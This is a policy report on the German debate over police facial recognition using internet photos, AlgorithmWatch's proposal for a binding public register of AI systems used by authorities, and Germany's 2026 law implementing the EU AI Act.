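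Later in 2024, the coalition that had rejected biometric surveillance in its agreement tried and failed to let the authorities compare faces with photos on the internet. The next government, of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, presented new drafts in March 2026. These would let the Federal Criminal Police Office, the Federal Police and criminal investigators use the comparison to identify or find suspects and witnesses. The migration office could use it to check the identity of foreigners without a valid passport.

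Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig argued that the change would only speed up searches investigators may already do by hand. According to Biometric Update's *German govt retries pitch to let police use facial recognition*, the government also stressed that it planned no permanent database or real-time surveillance of public webcams. Nearly 150,000 people had signed a petition against the proposals.

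The comparison with manual searches is reasonable where an officer checks a few profiles of a known suspect, but the software, unlike the officer, has to measure the faces of millions of other people.

### The 2026 statement

On 2 April 2026, in *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“*, Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann called on the government to withdraw the drafts and ban biometric mass recognition by public and private bodies. Vieth-Ditlmann had argued in 2024 that police had no legal basis. The drafts would create one, so he and Sombetzki had to show that such a law would itself be unlawful.

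They first argued that the search would take place secretly and affect everyone whose face or voice is on the internet, including in recordings of demonstrations, Pride events, union rallies and church services, or photos of children's birthday parties. They pointed out that the Constitutional Court had already set high standards for automatically scanning number plates, which are far less sensitive than faces. In their view, it made no difference that the photos were public, because the Court treats the automated collection and analysis of public personal data as an interference with basic rights.

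Their technical argument concerns the government's promise not to build a permanent database. To search for a face, software has to extract a biometric pattern from every photo it might match. Repeating this for each request would take too much computing, so someone has to collect the photos, process them in advance and store the results in a database. An expert report commissioned by AlgorithmWatch and an analysis by the Bundestag's research service both found that a search without a database was not practical.

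The AI Act prohibits AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through the untargeted scraping of images from the internet or surveillance footage. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann concluded that police would need systems the Act prohibits. Die Linke, however, objected in its Bundestag motion *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme* that the Act contains no clear ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, and gave automated searches of internet data as an example. The word "untargeted" leaves room for dispute, but a search of the whole internet for an unknown person is hard to describe as targeted.

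The drafts also allowed the authorities to send data to public bodies and private companies, including outside the EU, if they could not do the comparison themselves. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann suspected that the ministries had added this clause because they knew a search without a database would not work. German authorities could delete their own data after every search, as the drafts required, while a foreign company kept the database.

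One possible supplier was the American company Clearview AI, which offers such searches to law enforcement. The Dutch, French, Greek and Italian data protection authorities had fined it a total of €90.5 million, and the British authority another £7.5 million. The two authors argued that a state bound by the rule of law may not use an illegal service. This is their strongest point, because it does not depend on how narrowly the German police define their searches.

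They were also sceptical of the limit to serious crimes, because it relies on a list of offences that parliament regularly extends. WisteV (2026), an association of lawyers who specialise in economic crime, was more moderate. It expected investigators to use the new powers mainly for capital offences and organised crime, and sometimes for serious economic crime. But it found considerable constitutional and European law problems in the justice ministry's draft and called for a fundamental revision. The limit to serious crimes does not restrict the migration office's power, since a missing passport is enough to trigger it.

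A revised bill could meet several of the objections, for example by dropping the migration office's power and forbidding outsourcing to companies like Clearview, but Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann ruled out any version. At SNV, Vieth-Ditlmann and Wetzling had accepted bulk interception by the BND and concentrated on better control. He has not accepted that control could be enough for biometric recognition, although both methods process the data of huge numbers of people not suspected of anything. One possible explanation, based on his remarks on infrastructure, is that people at a demonstration can see the cameras, while few of them think about the BND.

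## A public register of state AI, the German implementing law and sustainability

At the Bundestag hearing in May 2024, Vieth-Ditlmann also asked for a public register of the AI systems that German authorities use. He developed the idea with Alina Lorenz, who wrote the technical concept for the register, and Jonas Botta, a legal scholar at the German Research Institute for Public Administration. In *Ein verbindliches KI-Transparenzregister für Deutschland*, dated May 2025, the three called for a single register that would bind both federal and state authorities. The paper came out of a research project funded by the Volkswagen Foundation, and AlgorithmWatch posted it in August 2025.

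### Why a register

German authorities use AI to answer questions from the public and to process tax returns, and some hope it will detect benefit fraud or predict crime. Vieth and Wagner noted in 2017 that people cannot switch to another authority. Unless they know that an authority uses AI, people cannot ask how it works or complain about it, and journalists, researchers and supervisors cannot check whether it violates basic rights.

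The AI Act already provides for an EU database of high-risk systems. At the hearing, Anke Domscheit-Berg of Die Linke asked what a register of all state AI would add to it. According to the Bundestag record, Vieth-Ditlmann replied that risk arises from the specific use of an AI system, never from the system itself. A program that summarises text, for example, is fairly harmless when it shortens press reports, but much riskier when it shortens an asylum interview for the official deciding the case.

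He cited estimates that only 5 to perhaps 15 percent of all AI systems count as high-risk, but did not name their source. If the authorities of one federal state used 200 AI systems and the estimates held for them, the EU database would include only 10 to 30 of those systems.

The real gap could be smaller, because the estimates cover all AI systems and the Act's high-risk list includes many typical state tasks, such as policing and border control. But the EU database has transparency exemptions for these two areas.

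Vieth-Ditlmann also expected a register to help the authorities themselves. They could learn from each other and avoid paying twice for the same development.

The federal government already runs a list, the *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* ("marketplace of AI opportunities"). In April 2025 it listed 48 systems in live use. Entries are voluntary, so nobody can tell how many systems are missing. Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues also found that many entries were hard to understand and that the list lacked quality checks. In their view, it mainly promotes AI within the administration.

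### What authorities would have to list

Under the proposal, federal and state authorities would list every AI system in live use, whatever its risk class, and keep the entry after shutting the system down. The authors included low-risk systems because such systems can still affect how people deal with the state, and because a list of only high-risk systems could give the impression that the state uses no others.

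Each entry has 27 fields in three groups. The right-hand column shows an invented entry:

| Group | Main fields | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | Name, type, address, website, role under the AI Act | A tax office that uses bought-in software |
| AI system | Purpose and effect, area of use, data used and how the system works, start and shutdown dates, link to the EU database | Marks tax returns with unusual expenses for a manual check, based on income, profession and earlier returns; in use since March 2025 |
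| Risk | Risk class, known risks and countermeasures, results of the data protection and fundamental rights assessments | Marks freelancers too often, so staff also check a random sample of other returns |

A freelancer who reads this entry could ask the tax office whether the software had marked their return. Users could also search and export the whole list, view it on a map or query it automatically.

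The authors left out details such as the amount and quality of the training data, because these change often and would take a lot of work to keep up to date. Anyone who needs more could contact the authority through the website listed in the entry. This sensibly keeps entries short, but it fits poorly with the 2017 paper on *Teilhabe*, in which Vieth and Wagner thought the choice of data usually mattered more than the mathematics.

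The proposal also excludes research projects, tests and pilots because many of them change or never go into service. But pilots can still affect people. The predictive policing software that Vieth and Wagner scored in 2017 was known mainly from pilots in a few cities, and residents there would not have found it in this register.

The definition of AI leaves another gap. The authors considered the AI Act's definition unclear but adopted it so that entries would be compatible with the EU database. A simple formula written by officials could fall outside that definition, even if it decides whose benefit application is checked more closely.

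### Operation and legal basis

Under the proposal, the authority that coordinates the AI Act in Germany would also run the register. It would check free-text entries by hand for accuracy and clarity, and users could report mistakes. Authorities that did not correct faulty entries in time could face sanctions, including fines. An independent advisory board with members from the administration, research, civil society and business would help develop the register.

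The government was planning to introduce a national register through internal rules alone, but the paper argued that this required a statute. The basic right to freedom of information does not oblige the state to publish anything new, because it only covers sources that are already open to the public. But the Constitutional Court requires parliament to decide all essential matters itself, especially where basic rights are concerned. This argument still leaves parliament free to decide against having a register.

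Federalism is a bigger obstacle because the Bundestag can regulate state authorities only where they carry out federal law, so it cannot create a complete register of both federal and state authorities' systems. Vieth-Ditlmann and his co-authors therefore recommended amending the constitution. They saw an opening for the register because the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had just agreed to seek an amendment that would let the federal government set digital standards and run IT systems for shared use.

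A treaty between the federal government and the states would also work, but the paper describes it as second best. Central supervision with real powers would interfere with the states' autonomy, so each level would probably have to supervise its own authorities. The treaty may still be the more realistic route to a register for all authorities, because a constitutional amendment needs a two-thirds majority in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat.

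### Duplication, workload and secrecy

A national register could duplicate the EU database. To avoid this, the paper proposes a technical interface between the two, which would also help authorities meet their duties under the AI Act. At the hearing, Vieth-Ditlmann said that the EU database would have standardised interfaces anyway, so a national extension would be no problem. EU law does not seem to prevent a national register. The AI Act is mainly a product safety law, and requiring German authorities to describe their software does not restrict trade in it.

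Sombetzki (2026) added in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* that the Netherlands already had a national register. She argued that EU lawmakers would have had to say so if they had wanted their database to replace it.

Lajla Fetic, an expert on AI governance, told the 2024 hearing that Germany could learn a lot from the Dutch. She recommended a register that public bodies could use as a source of ideas, and wanted the government to consult municipalities when building it. Neither she nor Vieth-Ditlmann said how complete the Dutch register was or whether anyone had used it for a complaint. The Dutch example therefore supports the claim that a national register is possible, but offers little evidence of its benefits. Sombetzki wrote that the existing registers had gaps, which AlgorithmWatch's concept was meant to close.

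The workload for authorities is harder to judge because the policy paper contains no cost estimate. To limit the work, the paper proposes standard answer options and leaves out tests and technical details. Sombetzki also expected savings because one binding register could replace several voluntary platforms. Even so, someone has to fill in 27 fields for each system, including harmless ones, and someone else has to check the entries. A shorter form for low-risk systems would reduce this work while keeping those systems in the register.

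The most difficult objection to the register is the need for secrecy. Police may fear that a public entry would help criminals avoid detection. The paper accepted that defence and intelligence work can justify secrecy, but rejected blanket exemptions, including for law enforcement and border control. An authority that wants to keep a system secret would have to justify this case by case to the body supervising the register, which would regularly report on such decisions.

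This is a reasonable compromise, because an entry describes a system's purpose and risks without explaining how to evade it. But the paper does not propose letting the supervisor overrule an authority that keeps too much secret. At SNV, Vieth-Ditlmann and Wetzling had criticised a similar weakness in the BND law, under which the service itself decides who counts as a journalist.

Büttner-Thiel of the start-up association proposed that parliamentary committees or a special authority examine security agencies' AI systems separately. This oversight could complement the register. The systems would then not be "completely hidden", and members of parliament could see the entries that the public cannot.

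### The implementing law

Germany needed a law to name the authorities responsible for the AI Act. The EU deadline for setting up supervision was 2 August 2025, but the digital ministry's draft law is dated 11 September. AlgorithmWatch responded on 9 October with *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* (Sombetzki, 2025), asking for a binding register of AI in all federal authorities. This was narrower than the register proposed in the policy paper, but the Bundestag could have created it without amending the constitution.

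The government's bill still contained no register when the digital committee discussed it on 23 March 2026. The experts included Sombetzki, for AlgorithmWatch, and Botta. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Botta (2026) wrote that the bill largely ignored transparency in the state's own use of AI. His view of the government's voluntary marketplace was more favourable than that in the 2025 paper. He called it a foundation that parliament should put into law and develop considerably.

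The bill compares with Vieth-Ditlmann's requests of May 2024 as follows:

| Request in May 2024 | Government bill, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Register of all state AI | None |
| Effective complaints procedure | A central complaints office, but no longer a requirement that the system be easily accessible |
| Independent advisory board | A general duty to involve civil society, business and research, but no board |
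| Explicit ban on biometric identification in public | None |

The bill made the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecoms, post and railways, the main supervisor, but left existing authorities responsible for areas such as finance and vehicles. Sombetzki and Botta both welcomed a central role for the Bundesnetzagentur, but Botta warned that the bill had no binding procedure for settling disputes between the authorities.

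The two experts mainly criticized how the bill handled high-risk AI in the most sensitive areas, such as law enforcement, migration, border control and the courts. It put these systems under a new chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur, made up of the agency's president and two vice-presidents. The chamber was supposed to be completely independent, but the government makes the final decision on who holds these posts. Sombetzki pointed out that one of the vice-presidents was responsible only for energy. The federal data protection commissioner, by contrast, is elected by the Bundestag, has a separate budget and must have experience in data protection.

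Botta went further and concluded that the chamber violated EU law, because it had no budget of its own and its members did not need to know data protection law. He and Sombetzki favoured the data protection authorities for this task. The September draft had also put state authorities under the chamber, which Botta considered unconstitutional. The government had corrected this in the bill.

He also objected that the bill exempted public bodies from all fines under the AI Act. In his reading, member states may decide how to fine their authorities but may not exempt them entirely. The exemption put the government far from the register proposal, which included possible fines for authorities that failed to correct their entries.

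Money was another problem. An earlier version from August 2025 provided for 99.7 posts and €9.79 million a year in staff costs for specialist tasks, but by March 2026 this had fallen to 33.2 posts and €3.678 million. An agency with a third of the planned staff would struggle to check thousands of register entries by hand, so a register would need extra money.

Sombetzki criticised the government for failing to spell out the existing bans on biometric identification. This omission matters most for searches of recordings and for private companies.

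Hausding's *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) announced that the Bundestag would vote on the law on 11 June 2026. A day later, ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported that it had passed. The Bundesrat cleared it in July. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026), the association of Germany's technical inspection companies welcomed the central supervision and urged the authorities to build it up quickly.

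The law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU deadline. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it was taking on its central role immediately. Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026) summarises the law as covering the responsible authorities, support for innovation and fines. This matches the outline of the bill, but it is unclear whether the Bundestag changed the details on the chamber, transparency or biometric identification before the vote.

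Nothing in the record links the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur to Vieth-Ditlmann, who had not named an authority at the 2024 hearing.

According to the Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), the government presented a bill in October 2026 to expand the use of AI in the migration administration. A register would be particularly useful there because many of the people affected know little about German authorities and have a lot to lose from a wrong decision.

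### Sustainability of AI

Vieth-Ditlmann's staff page also lists the sustainability of AI as one of his two main subjects, but no text or talk on it under his own name has been found. The closest link to his other work is Sombetzki's statement of March 2026, in which she wanted register entries to include energy use, greenhouse gas emissions and the indirect use of resources. The policy paper he co-wrote a year earlier has no field for any of these. Adding one would be useful, though an authority that rents AI from a cloud company could fill it in only if the company supplied the figures.
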